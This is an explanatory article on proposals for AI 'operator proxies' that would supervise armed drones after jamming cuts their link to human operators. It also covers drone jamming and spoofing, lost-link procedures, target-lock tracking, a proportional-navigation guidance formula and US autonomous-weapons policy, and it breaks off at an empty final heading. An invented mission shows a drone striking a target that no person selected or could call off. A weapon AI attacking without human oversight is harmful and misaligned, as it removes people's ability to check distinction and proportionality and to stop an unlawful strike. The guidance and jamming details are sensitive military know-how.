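# AI proxies that learn from weapon operators and take over when communications are jammed

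## Jamming, lost links and the people who supervise weapons

An operator proxy is an AI model that learns how a weapon's human supervisors make decisions and takes over when they lose contact with the weapon. Feldman, Dant and Dreany proposed the idea in 2024 for weapons that an AI already steers while a human operator watches and corrects it. They were responding to enemy jamming of the radio links that armed forces use to control large numbers of uncrewed weapons. When the jamming succeeds, a weapon loses its human supervisor while it is still armed and moving.

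Someone has to decide in advance what a weapon will do when it loses its link to the person supervising it. A designer can hand supervision to an AI proxy, restrict the weapon to finishing an attack that a person has already chosen, or let it choose targets within limits that people set before launch. The best choice depends partly on how and how often links fail, and partly on what the law requires of the human supervisor.

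### How jamming breaks a link

An uncrewed aircraft usually relies on radio signals from its operator and from navigation satellites such as GPS, which it uses to work out its position. The operator sends commands to the aircraft over what the FAA, the US aviation regulator, calls the uplink. The aircraft sends back its camera picture and status reports over the downlink.

Much of the evidence from Ukraine concerns first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that an operator flies into a target while watching the camera picture through goggles. They receive commands on one channel and send video on another, as Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) explains. To jam a drone, the defender finds the operator's frequency and transmits a stronger signal on it, so that the receiver can no longer pick out the commands. The jammer's distance counts as much as its power. In open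 air a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so the ratio of jamming to command signal at the drone is roughly

J/S = (P_J / P_S) × (d_S / d_J)²

where P_J and P_S are the transmitting powers of the jammer and the operator, and d_J and d_S are their distances from the drone. Suppose both transmit at the same power, and the drone is 10 kilometres from its operator and 1 kilometre from a jammer beside the target. The jamming then arrives 100 times stronger. A drone is therefore most likely to lose its commands on the final approach, when the operator is deciding whether to strike.

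Video travels from the drone to a receiver near the operator, so a jammer's signal has to reach that receiver to block it. An operator who loses the picture may still be able to send commands but has nothing to base them on. Schwennesen, in *Eyewitness to war*, regards video as an acute weakness on both sides, since nearly all FPV operators fly by it. Satellite navigation is easier to jam than the video or command link because its signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground. A drone without it drifts off course and may be unable to navigate back.

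Spoofing, unlike jamming, involves sending false signals that the receiver accepts as genuine. In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026), a Ukrainian officer with the call sign Secret describes how his unit posed as the operators of Russian drones and sent them a command to reconnect. The drones disconnected from their real controller, failed to find it again and fell to the ground. False satellite signals can also shift a drone's estimate of its own position. Iran may have used that method in 2011 to capture an RQ-170, an American surveillance drone, but the American and Iranian governments gave conflicting accounts and the aircraft may simply have failed, according to the textbook chapter *Case Studies in Risk for UAS*. Schwennesen judges Russian forces to be much better at jamming than at systematic spoofing. Jamming is easier to manage for a weapon with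 a backup supervisor, because software can detect a dead link far more easily than it can detect false commands.

### What a drone does when the link is gone

Engineers have long planned for a lost link, the state in which an uncrewed system can no longer exchange data with its operator. The aircraft may circle at a set point (loiter), fly home, land at a preset site, continue along its route or destroy itself. The FAA's guidance for air traffic controllers, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, calls for at least a preset route, circling points, altitudes and communications procedures, along with places to end the flight if nobody can recover the aircraft. Military procedures look similar. Fern and colleagues, working with NASA, used the flight manual of the MQ-9, a large military drone, and interviews with pilots to simulate existing procedures and see how well air traffic controllers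 coped. In two of the procedures, the aircraft returned to base by a fixed route, in one case after a one-minute delay. A timer can also trigger self-destruction if the aircraft hears nothing from authorised controllers for long enough.

These procedures make the aircraft predictable, which controllers need in shared airspace but an enemy can exploit on a battlefield. When jammed, some Russian drones turn back towards the last place where they had a stable signal. Secret's unit jams a drone until it turns round, stops until it comes forward again, and repeats this until the drone runs out of fuel.

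Small drones have fewer options. An FPV drone under jamming crashes, or returns to base if it has that function. Matthew Corbett, a US Army officer writing for the Modern War Institute, notes that a person has to handle flight control, camera, navigation and final guidance in all but a few systems. The autonomous systems that armies field can keep flying without a link, but they follow a rigid mission plan and cannot change their tasks when the mission changes. Even when a drone returns safely, its operators have lost the chance to attack, which is tolerable if links seldom fail, but in Ukraine they fail constantly.

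It is harder to establish how many drones jamming stops. Robert Brovdi, who commanded a Ukrainian drone regiment, put the success rate of FPV drones on both sides at 20 to 40 per cent in late 2024, in an interview covered in Kyiv Post's *FPV Drones Effective in 20-40% of Ukrainian and Russian Strikes, Commander Says*. He listed jamming among the causes of failure, along with faulty electronics, early detonation and small-arms fire. In *More than 50% of enemy aerial targets are jammed by EW systems*, Maksym Skoretskyi, head of electronic warfare for Ukraine's Ground Forces, credits jamming with neutralising over half of all Russian aerial targets, a total that includes missiles and many kinds of drones. An earlier analysis by the Institute for the Study of War, covered in Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*, concerned long-range Shahed-type drones. Most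 Shaheds of that period flew to preset coordinates without an operator, so their losses reflect jammed navigation more than lost contact with an operator. None of these figures separates out the weapons that lost supervision in flight, which are the ones relevant to a proxy. The figures do support the weaker claim that jamming is routine and that both armies lose a large share of their drones to it.

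### Better links

A proxy is needed only when the link fails, and both armies have worked hard to make links harder to break. One method is to change frequency. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy (2026) reports from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers that drones in Ukraine worked mainly at 868 and 915 megahertz in 2023 but have since spread across a band from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. Molloy adds that there are too few jammers along the front to cover that band. Schwennesen also concludes that interference with control links has not disabled Ukraine's small-drone fleet.

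Some drones are controlled through a fibre-optic cable instead of by radio, so their link can't be jammed. The cable, which is thinner than fishing line, unspools as the drone flies and carries commands and video. Russian forces first used such drones in large numbers in the Kursk region in August 2024, according to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*. Molloy gives a typical range of 15 to 25 kilometres for January 2026 and cites later reports of 40 to 50. The spool is heavy, which reduces the explosive load. The cable catches on trees, so operators in wooded country fly slowly, and in Kursk soldiers shot the slow drones down with shotguns. A broken cable also cuts the link to the operator. *Fiber-optic cable breaks, manufacturing defects, and "friendly fire"* quotes a Ukrainian military spokesman who, citing intercepted Russian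 communications, said that one Russian drone in five is lost to a broken cable or a flat battery, without separating the two causes. Cable is also unsuitable for the long-range strike drones that Ukraine has tested at over 3,000 kilometres.

Relay drones extend radio links by hovering high up and passing signals to drones beyond the operator's reach. In Novyny.LIVE's *Hunting drones*, the head of a Ukrainian jammer manufacturer says that late in 2025 Ukrainians found cameras, antennas and networking modems on downed Shaheds, which had been passing data to and from an operator along a chain of aircraft. Each step in such a chain is still a radio link, and an enemy who jams or shoots down one relay may cut off the drones beyond it.

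Satellite links have the longest range. Ukrainian units fly drones well beyond radio range by fitting them with dishes for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, or Starshield, its military version. In October 2026 the connection began to fail on drones above a certain speed, and they crashed, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine*. Who ordered the limit is disputed. The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry said on 24 October that both networks worked again at over 400 kilometres an hour, but UA.NEWS's *Disruptions to Starshield's operations could make it harder* (2026) describes limits that persisted over occupied territory. The effect on air defence was modest. Ukraine's interception rate for Russian jet-powered drones fell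 from 77 to about 74 per cent, according to the Institute for the Study of War's count, cited in Cybernews' *Here’s how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine’s defenses* (2026). Strike units fared worse, losing drones and cancelling missions. Enemy jamming caused neither this disruption nor the one in July 2025, when a software fault took Starlink down along the whole front for about two and a half hours, according to Reuters reporting summarised in Mediafax's *Pana globală Starlink a afectat comunicațiile militare ale Ucrainei*.

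Better communication links make losing contact rarer, especially at short range, but it remains a serious possibility for weapons that fly long distances.

### People in and on the loop

Soldiers and lawyers describe human control by a person's position relative to the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. A human in the loop takes part directly in the critical decision, while a human on the loop watches the system carry out stages of the task by itself and can intervene. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, Irina Terekh, who runs the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, says the company uses both approaches.

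The US Department of Defense defines formal classes for these ideas in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon, the "in the loop" class, engages only the targets or target groups that a human operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) gives the example of "fire and forget" missiles, which need no more help once a person has picked the target. Drones with target lock, software that keeps following a target a person has marked, work the same way. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If nobody supervises it, the human is "out of the loop", in the terms of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). If an operator can monitor it and halt an attack, the human is "on the loop", but the weapon still counts as autonomous under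 the directive, according to the definition in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Outside the directive, writers routinely conflate the classes, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and an update of the directive is pending.

A lost link affects some classes of weapon more than others. A fire-and-forget missile needs no human decision after launch. A weapon with a human on the loop needs the link for as long as it is in action, and if the link fails and the weapon keeps fighting, the human is out of the loop without anyone having decided that. The operator proxy would fill this gap by putting software on the loop in place of the person. The directive does not clearly allow this. Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that the directive's 2023 edition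 dropped the word "human" before "operator" but defined an operator as a person.

### What the law asks of an attacker

People who supervise weapons, whether nearby or remotely, must follow the law of war and rules of engagement. Rules of engagement are commanders' orders on when, where and against whom their forces may use force, and how much. They cannot override the law of war, but they are often stricter, and a commander can change them overnight. The US Department of Defense requires people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to follow both.

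Three duties in the law of war matter most here, and their standard wording comes from the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. They apply, for example, to an operator whose drone is following a truck.

- **Distinction** means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The operator has to tell an army truck from one that delivers bread.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the civilian harm to be expected would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. If the army truck stops outside a crowded clinic, striking it there may be unlawful even though the truck is a proper target.
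- **Precaution** means doing what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians, for instance by waiting until the truck drives on. It includes calling off an attack when it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

Distinction depends partly on recognising people and objects, which software can do to some degree. Proportionality requires weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage, and the treaty provides no formula for comparing them. Precaution is the hardest to apply when the link is lost, because the person who should call off the attack can no longer reach the weapon.

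### Learning by imitation

The proxy is supposed to acquire its judgement through imitation learning, which means training a model to do what a human did in recorded situations. A home thermostat can work this way. For some weeks it records each time the householder turns the heating up or down, along with the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and whether anyone is at home. A learning program then adjusts a model to predict the householder's actions from these situations as closely as it can, and the thermostat sets the heating from the model's predictions. The model learns a habit such as warming the kitchen before seven from the examples, without anyone writing a rule, but it does not learn the reasons for the habit. If the householder kept the house warm in March because a baby was ill, the records include the heating but not the illness. If all the records date from spring and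 summer, they contain no example of what to do in a hard frost.

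## The proposal: an AI proxy that learns by shadowing operators

*War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) proposes an operator proxy that would learn to supervise weapons much as the home thermostat learned from one householder and then ran the heating alone. Feldman and Dant work for ASRC Federal, a US government contractor, and Dreany works for the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab, but the paper does not represent the views of the US government. It is a position paper whose arguments are based on military history, chess and the known weaknesses of neural networks.

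### Earlier versions of the idea

Feldman and Dant had already written about human control of AI weapons in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019). With Massey, they predicted that successful AI would gradually push people out of the loop, leaving them first to supervise and finally only to mind a kill switch, unless a treaty prevented it. They also warned that when a system ranks the options and leaves the choice to a person, a hurried user will soon pick the top option every time if it is usually right.

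Their remedy was to have known individuals, called "mentors", train the system during the current deployment, under that deployment's rules of engagement. A user could then trace a recommendation back to the mentor behind it. For weapons that act too fast for this, experts would teach the system in war games slowed to a human pace. The 2019 paper nevertheless ended by favouring regulation and prohibition of such weapons. By 2024, Feldman and Dant were describing AI-assisted warfare as inevitable and already under way.

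The elephant comparison comes from a 2023 opinion piece that Dant and his colleague Eric Velte wrote for C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet. They argued that armed forces wrongly see only two options: AI that people supervise closely, which is slow, and AI that nobody supervises, which is dangerous. They proposed a new military job, the AI operator, modelled on the mahout who raises, trains and handles an elephant. ASRC Federal says the piece drew on a white paper by Dant, Feldman and Dreany. Velte and Dant did not mention an AI proxy, and they remarked that mahouts never trained elephants to send them into battle alone. They left open what should happen when the operator can't reach the weapon, a gap that the AI proxy in the 2024 paper is meant to fill.

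### The mahout and the soldiers in the tower

Feldman and colleagues credit Pyrrhus, a Greek king who fought Rome, with dividing the work of operating a war elephant. The mahout controlled the animal, while soldiers in a tower on its back did the fighting. In this analogy, the modern warfighter corresponds to the soldiers, planning the mission and directing the fight. The battlefield AI is the elephant, the operator is a remote mahout, and the proxy is a second, mechanical mahout in the battle area.

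The operator's task is to keep the battlefield AI doing its job properly. That includes stopping it from attacking the wrong target, but Feldman and colleagues also want operators to step in when it fails to attack a target that it should. A proxy that takes over the whole task would therefore sometimes prompt the weapon to attack, as well as stop it from attacking.

The analogy fits jamming rather well. A mahout sat on the elephant's neck, where no enemy could cut the connection between them. Remote operators have lost that advantage, and a proxy close to the weapon would restore it. In the 2024 paper's account of a battle between Alexander and Darius in 331 BC, Darius's elephants, hemmed in and without their mahouts, lashed out in all directions and did more harm to their own side than to Alexander's. Feldman and colleagues compare them to a drone swarm that loses its communications. But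 the story shows only that a powerful animal needs a handler, not that software can learn the handler's job.

Feldman and colleagues also do not explain who would change the mission if the battle changed while communications were jammed. Jamming that cuts off the operator may well cut off the warfighter too, and the proxy learns only from the operator.

### One model or several

The 2024 paper contrasts two ways of organising AI weapons. In the first, which it calls brittle, a single warfighter runs three weapons, each controlled by a copy of the same AI model. The warfighter can easily become overloaded and often cannot change how the model behaves. An enemy who finds a way to fool the model can defeat all three weapons.

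Feldman and colleagues prefer a design in which the weapons use several models, each with a different structure or different training data. A diverse team of operators monitors the models and switches to another when one performs poorly, while the warfighter supervises the weapons without steering each one.

The second design makes a decoy much less likely to fool every weapon, but more likely to fool some of them. Suppose an enemy decoy has a 10 per cent chance of fooling any given model. If every weapon runs the same model, that is also the chance of fooling them all. If the weapons are divided among three models with unrelated weaknesses, the chance of fooling them all falls to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, but the chance of fooling at least one model rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. Somebody therefore has to notice the fooled model and replace it.

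The calculation also assumes that the weaknesses are unrelated. In 2019 Feldman and colleagues pointed out that adapting a ready-made model to a new task changes only a small part of its network, so the original's weak points probably remain. The same decoy could therefore fool three models adapted from one original. To avoid this, Velte and Dant proposed in C4ISRNET that separate teams build the models from separate data, which costs more.

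When jamming cuts off the human operators, the proxy has to do the noticing and replacing. If every weapon carries a copy of the same proxy, an enemy may once again need to find only one weakness. Feldman and colleagues use the plural "proxies" but do not say whether they would differ from one another.

### How the proxy would work

The proxy first trains alongside its operators in simulations and live exercises, where it learns their patterns, tactics and strategies. It keeps learning during real operations, so its model of the operators should reflect the current fight as well as past training.

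While the link works, the proxy stays at what Feldman and colleagues call a passive level. It follows the operators' actions and may alert them if the battlefield AI seems to be departing from the rules of engagement. When the operators can no longer supervise, the proxy moves to an active level, where it supervises the battlefield AI in their place and tries to keep to the patterns they established. A separate, rule-based failsafe can override the proxy and withdraw the weapon.

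Operators and proxies would monitor the battlefield AI "at a neural network level". A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and each unit responds more or less strongly to what it receives. Operators would watch displays of these responses, along with maps of the parts of an image that most affect the model's output. Feldman and colleagues expect a healthy model to show activity that is complex but not chaotic. If the same anomaly appears across a large share of the models, they want the weapons to stop fighting immediately. The sample displays in their paper come from GPT language models and from research on where people look in a scene, not from weapons.

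These displays may reveal a confused model, but much less about whether an attack is lawful. If an army truck stops outside a crowded clinic, the network may recognise the truck correctly and show ordinary activity while it prepares a disproportionate strike. To check an attack against the rules of engagement, the proxy would need information about the clinic, the people in it and the value of the truck. Feldman and colleagues do not explain how it would get or weigh this information.

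The supervisor, whether human or proxy, can replace one model with another, run several at once to compare their outputs, or shut the battlefield AI down and fall back on a rule-based system. The paper is less clear about how much of this the proxy may do alone. Feldman and colleagues suggest that weapons might carry a model for avoiding the enemy, a model for engaging and, for very special conditions, a model with unrestricted targeting. They want switching of this kind to stay under direct human control, probably with a time limit. Under that rule, a proxy cut off from its human operators could not make such a switch, but elsewhere they give "human/AI-proxy" operators a general power to switch models.

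### An invented mission

The following example is an illustration. The events are made up, and so are some details that the 2024 paper leaves open.

- Minute 0: A warfighter sends an armed drone to find and destroy rocket launchers along 15 kilometres of road. The drone carries three models, A, B and C. The operator chooses A, which works well over open fields. The proxy gets the same displays as the operator and begins to predict her decisions.
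- Minute 6: Over woodland, model A's label for a parked vehicle flickers between "lorry" and "launcher". The operator switches to model B. The proxy had predicted the switch, so it has little to learn from it.
- Minute 11: Model B prepares to attack a launcher beside a clinic while the operator is busy with another drone. The proxy alerts her, and she stops the attack.
- Minute 14: Model B marks a vehicle in a field as a launcher. The operator has just heard by telephone that farmers are moving machinery there, so she rejects the target. The proxy had predicted that she would accept it. It becomes more likely to reject similar targets, but it has no record of the telephone call.
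- Minute 17: Jamming cuts the link, and the proxy takes over.
- Minute 20: Model B finds a launcher on open ground. All three models agree and their internal activity looks normal. The proxy does not intervene, and the drone attacks.
- Minute 26: Smoke drifts across the road and the models begin to disagree. The proxy tries model C, sees no improvement and disables the battlefield AI. The failsafe flies the drone home.
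- Minute 34: The link returns, and the operator learns of the attack 14 minutes after it happened.

No human selected the target at minute 20 or could have called off the attack. The proxy did not select the target either, but let the battlefield AI proceed, as the operator might have done. Feldman and colleagues do not say whether a proxy would have to approve each attack or whether an attack would go ahead unless the proxy objected. A proxy that stopped responding would block the attack under the first rule and allow it under the second.

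The operator stopped an attack because the proxy alerted her at minute 11. If the proxy later trains on the log of that decision, it is partly learning from itself. Velte and Dant warned in C4ISRNET that the better a system works, the more readily people trust it when it is wrong. As an operator comes to rely on the proxy's alerts, she will supply fewer independent decisions for it to learn from. One remedy would be to record her decision before showing her the alert, but in combat the delay could defeat the alert's purpose.

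### What shadow mode does in cars

Feldman and colleagues model the proxy's training on "shadow driving" in the self-driving car industry, though they cite no source for the practice. Tesla popularised the idea as "shadow mode". In October 2016 the company announced that its new cars would run self-driving software in the background, to record when it might have avoided or caused an accident had it been in command (Chapman 2016, *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars*). Tesla later described the method in a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which Automotive Testing Technology International quoted in 2018. The features run without touching the car's controls, and engineers compare their output with how people drive.

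Shadow mode also helps to train the software, so the comparison with the proxy is partly sound. *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving*, a 2023 survey, describes it as a way to derive training signals from human drivers' decisions, and covers training both in the cloud and on the vehicle.

 

Tesla put the dataset for a new version of Autopilot, its driver assistance system, through the shadow-mode loop seven times before the first release, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed's account of a 2021 talk by the company.

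Shadow mode is limited as a test, though, because the system's decisions don't affect what happens. Wang (2021), in *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, studied a virtual car that receives data from a real car's sensors but can't move the real car. Suppose the human driver brakes behind a lorry where the virtual car would have changed lanes. The cameras still film the back of the lorry, but the virtual car needs the view from the next lane. Wang recalculated the positions of surrounding objects from the virtual car's point of view, and treated the lifetime of each virtual car as a key setting. Wang, Storms and Winner (2022), in *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing*, showed in two simulated cases and one real one that the method can uncover dangerous situations without risk. But recalculating positions can't show how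 other drivers would have reacted to the lane change.

Researchers therefore distinguish open-loop tests, in which a model only makes predictions, from closed-loop tests, in which its choices affect what happens next. On nuPlan, a driving benchmark, the open-loop score measures how closely a model's planned path matches an expert's, according to *Sequence of Expert* (2025). For the closed-loop score, the model drives in simulation and is graded on severe failures, efficiency and comfort. A good open-loop score does not guarantee a good closed-loop score, as *CriticalScenes* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

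The proxy's passive level is an open-loop test, so a proxy might agree with its operators for years without anyone learning how it supervises alone. Armed forces could find out by cutting the link in simulations and exercises and leaving the proxy in charge. Feldman and colleagues mention simulations and exercises as places for the proxy to learn but do not propose this test.

The proxy also shadows a different kind of work from driving. A driver steers almost continuously, so every minute on the road yields new examples, whereas an operator supervises a machine that already steers itself and may go a long time without intervening. The nearest equivalent in the car industry would be a model that learns when to take the wheel from a safety driver in a self-driving test car. If an operator intervenes at 5 moments out of 1,000, a useless proxy that never intervenes will still agree with her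 99.5 per cent of the time.

*Arguing Machines*, a demonstration in a Tesla, is a closer precedent for the passive level. A second neural network runs alongside Autopilot, and disagreement between the two suggests that the situation is difficult. When the human steers, the network compares its choice with the driver's and can warn of a disagreement, since the driver may be distracted. A proxy that watches both the battlefield AI and the operator is much like this network, but in the demonstration a person is present to respond to the warning.

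### What the paper leaves out

Feldman and colleagues do not specify a learning algorithm for the proxy, or which of the operator's displays, messages and conversations it would receive. The choice of inputs matters, as the telephone call at minute 14 shows, because a proxy can't learn to respond to information it never receives.

They present no training data either, and suitable data may be hard to find. They are asking armed forces to create the job of AI operator, so there is no large archive of operators' decisions. War games could supply some data, but somebody would first have to train the operators and then run the games with working versions of the battlefield AI.

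Training on diverse operators creates another problem. Feldman and colleagues want operators with different backgrounds because they will notice different things. Suppose one experienced operator would withdraw a drone from a smoky road and another would switch models and continue. A proxy trained on both needs a way to resolve the disagreement, and averaging the two may produce a choice neither would make. A proxy trained on only one of them misses what the other would notice. Several proxies could vote, but then a designer has to decide what a weapon in flight should do when the vote is split.

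The paper reports no experiment and sets no criteria for success, such as how often a proxy should agree with its operators, which mistakes would disqualify it, or what it should outperform. Comparing the proxy with human operators would show how well it copies them. For deciding whether to field it, a comparison with a drone that flies home when it loses its link would be more useful, because that drone is one of the available alternatives.

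### Is a proxy acting alone still a team?

Feldman and colleagues base their case on the difference between complementation and substitution. Complementation combines people and machines so that they work better together than either does alone, while substitution uses only whichever is more capable. Their model is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. The former world champion Garry Kasparov introduced it in 1998. Military writers call human-machine teams centaurs, and *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) describes "centaur warfighting" as combining machine precision with human awareness of the situation.

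By this definition, the proxy is complementation only while the link works. Once the link fails, one machine supervises another with no human involved. That is a serious loss given what the authors say people contribute: creativity, a grasp of context and the ability to adapt to situations outside a model's training. They describe AI as good at imitating patterns, and that is the ability that remains under jamming.

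The difficulty is clearer in the conclusion, where Feldman and colleagues describe substitution as a human on the loop waiting to take over if the AI misbehaves. The proxy reverses these roles, with a machine waiting to take over if the humans drop out. They partly concede the point when they write that the proxy would provide "a semblance of human oversight". They also want AI to fill in only when human intervention becomes impossible, which makes substitution less frequent but does not eliminate it.

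The best reply is that human influence continues after the link is lost. People chose the models, trained the proxy and corrected the battlefield AI until moments before the jamming began, and the proxy then continues the patterns they set. On this view, the team worked together before the jamming, and the weapon is still acting on the result.

A chess study that Feldman and colleagues cite gives this reply some support. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, followed 112 players through three kinds of tournament. In conventional chess, people played unaided. In centaur chess, they could consult a program, or engine, during the game. In engine chess, the program made every move, but people had selected and tuned it. Skill at ordinary chess strongly predicted results in conventional games and had almost no effect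 in the other two. A separate skill at working with engines, which the researchers estimated from earlier results, did matter. Players one standard deviation better at it were 8.4 per cent less likely to lose an engine game.

So human preparation can affect what a machine later does by itself. The evidence is thin, because it comes from only 122 engine games. When Krakowski and colleagues also accounted for engine strength, they had data for just 74 games and the effect was no longer statistically significant, which they attributed to the smaller sample. Chess also has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike a battlefield. The study did not test whether a human and an engine together beat an engine playing alone.

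The study offers better support for the human operator than for the proxy. Krakowski and colleagues traced the backgrounds of 12 tournament winners in centaur and engine chess, and found that 10 had studied computer science, data science or software engineering. Few were distinguished chess players. This fits the idea that managing AI models is a specialist skill, separate from fighting, and that armed forces should train people for it. But the engine chess players prepared a program to play chess, and did not train a second program to imitate how they supervised the first.

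The reply is also not enough to support the proxy, because human choices carry over into any weapon that people prepare before launch. Someone who picks a target for a fire-and-forget missile determines what it does after the link is lost, and so does someone who limits a drone to a set area and time. The proxy adds the ability to respond to events that nobody foresaw while the link was working, but in those cases it has the fewest human patterns to follow.

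## The view that a cut-off weapon may only finish what a person chose

A drone that loses its link doesn't need an AI proxy for its operator if it may attack only a target that a person chose while the link was working. If no one chose a target, the drone flies home, circles or lands. The US Department of Defense wrote this limit into its policy in 2012, and target lock lets small drones comply with it.

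### Why the moment of choice matters

An operator who marks a truck has just looked at it and at the road and houses around it. She can use what she saw, and whatever she has heard by radio or telephone, to judge distinction and proportionality for that truck. The software only has to keep the truck in view and steer towards it. Engineers can test this by counting how often the drone hits what the operator marked, but they have no similarly simple count for whether a model's assessment of the risk to the houses would match hers.

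The limit also reduces the damage bad software can do. A drone that loses its link before anyone has marked a target attacks nothing, however poorly it tells trucks from buses. If a drone locked onto a target destroys a bread van, investigators can ask who marked the van and what that person could see on the screen. The enemy also gains less from jamming, since cutting the link in the last few hundred metres no longer saves the target.

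### How target lock works

The operator flies the drone until the target appears on the video, places a box over it and confirms. Software on the drone stores the picture inside the box. In each new camera frame, it searches near the target's last position for the patch that matches best. It also updates the stored picture, because the target looks larger and its shape changes on camera as the drone approaches.

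A guidance program then turns the truck's position in the frame into steering commands. A drone that always pointed straight at a moving truck would end up chasing it from behind. Many homing weapons avoid this with a rule called proportional navigation:

a = N × V × ω

Here a is the sideways acceleration, V is the weapon's closing speed on the target, ω is how fast the direction to the target is turning, and N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. If the direction stops turning while the distance shrinks, the weapon is on a collision course and needs no correction. A drone can measure or estimate these quantities with its own camera and motion sensors, so radio jamming does not interrupt the calculation.

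The operator has to lock the weapon onto a target before the link fails. If jamming cuts the video 1 kilometre from the target, but she can't recognise a truck until the drone is 500 metres away, she can't mark it, however good the tracking software is. A sharper camera would help, as would a radio that keeps working for another 500 metres.

Trackers also lose their targets, for example when smoke covers the road or the truck passes behind trees. If two similar trucks then emerge, the software may follow the wrong one. The drone has then in effect chosen a vehicle that nobody marked, though its designers might call this reacquiring the target. A designer who takes the limit seriously would make the drone break off when the match becomes doubtful and would accept more misses.

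### The record in the field

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module of this kind, the TFL-1, which guides an FPV drone through its final approach after the pilot has marked a target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, gave the best-known estimate of what such technology achieves in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). Bondar put the success rate of drone attacks at 10 to 20 per cent under manual control and around 70 to 80 per cent with autonomous navigation. On average, a unit needs between six and seven drones for each hit at a 15 per cent success rate and 1.3 at 75 per cent.

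Those figures do not come from a controlled trial, and crews with and without the software may differ in skill, choice of target and the weather they fly in. Brovdi's higher estimate for FPV drones in general also shows how much the baseline varies. Faulty electronics and small-arms fire can stop a locked drone as easily as any other. A hit rate also measures only whether the drone struck the object, not whether the operator was right to mark it.

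In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could adjust its path after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets with its onboard vision, and detonate on impact. Large aircraft parked on a military airfield suit this method unusually well because they don't move, are easy to distinguish from other objects, and seldom have civilians nearby. Just Security does not report how many drones lost their signal, so the raid is evidence that armed forces use the method, but weak evidence of its reliability under jamming.

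American weapons have had similar functions for some time. The Switchblade 600 is a small drone that circles before diving on its target. Early versions could pursue a selected target after losing the data link, although operators flew them for most of the mission.

With target lock, the operator must still fly the drone to the area, find and recognise the target, and decide whether to strike. The software takes over for the last stretch of the flight, where jamming is strongest.

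### The American rule

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first edition of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, limited what semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms could do when communications were degraded or lost. Designers had to make sure that such a weapon would not then select and engage any target or target group that an authorised human operator had not already selected.

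This rule was a condition for the ordinary approval process, not an outright ban. A weapon that broke it could still go ahead if two under secretaries and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved it before formal development and again before fielding.

The 2023 edition of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* omits the sentence about lost communications. Neither of two close readings of the new text, one by Human Rights Watch and the other by Scharre in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), mentions the deletion. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, covered only the changes he considered most significant. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, said that one aim of the rewrite was to clarify the language, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts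 for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023). The drafters may simply have thought the sentence redundant.

Most of its effect survives elsewhere in the 2023 text. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon makes no exception for jamming. A weapon intended to work autonomously in even one mode needs senior review, with a few exemptions, mainly for defence. A strike drone that starts choosing its own targets when the link fails has such a mode. The department also requires a weapon that can't complete an engagement within the intended time and area to end it or get further input from the operator. Jamming blocks that input, so the weapon has to end the engagement.

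The 2023 text nevertheless gives designers less direct guidance. The 2012 text stated in one sentence what a drone must not do when its link failed. Designers now have to work this out from a review procedure, a general rule about time and place, and a definition that depends on what the weapon is "intended" to do. The department also counts jamming and degraded communications as causes of failure, and tells developers to minimise failures. By this it means reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and it does not require a weapon to avoid all risk by never attacking.

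In one respect the new text is stricter. It defines a specific target group as a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes a general class, such as one model of tank. Scharre calls this the most significant clarification in the directive. An operator therefore can't satisfy the definition by telling a drone before launch to attack tanks. Nor would it be enough to pick a place and leave the object to the machine, as Russian operators reportedly did in July 2026, when a drone sent to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia picked out its own target there and killed three civilians, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*

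The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in urgent cases. Under the 2012 edition of the directive, three officials jointly could request a waiver, but Scharre points out that the 2023 wording lets any one of them do so. A commander losing most of his drones to jamming could probably make a good case for urgency. The directive binds only the US Department of Defense, so Ukrainian and Russian units are free to set their own rules.

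### The update ordered in 2026

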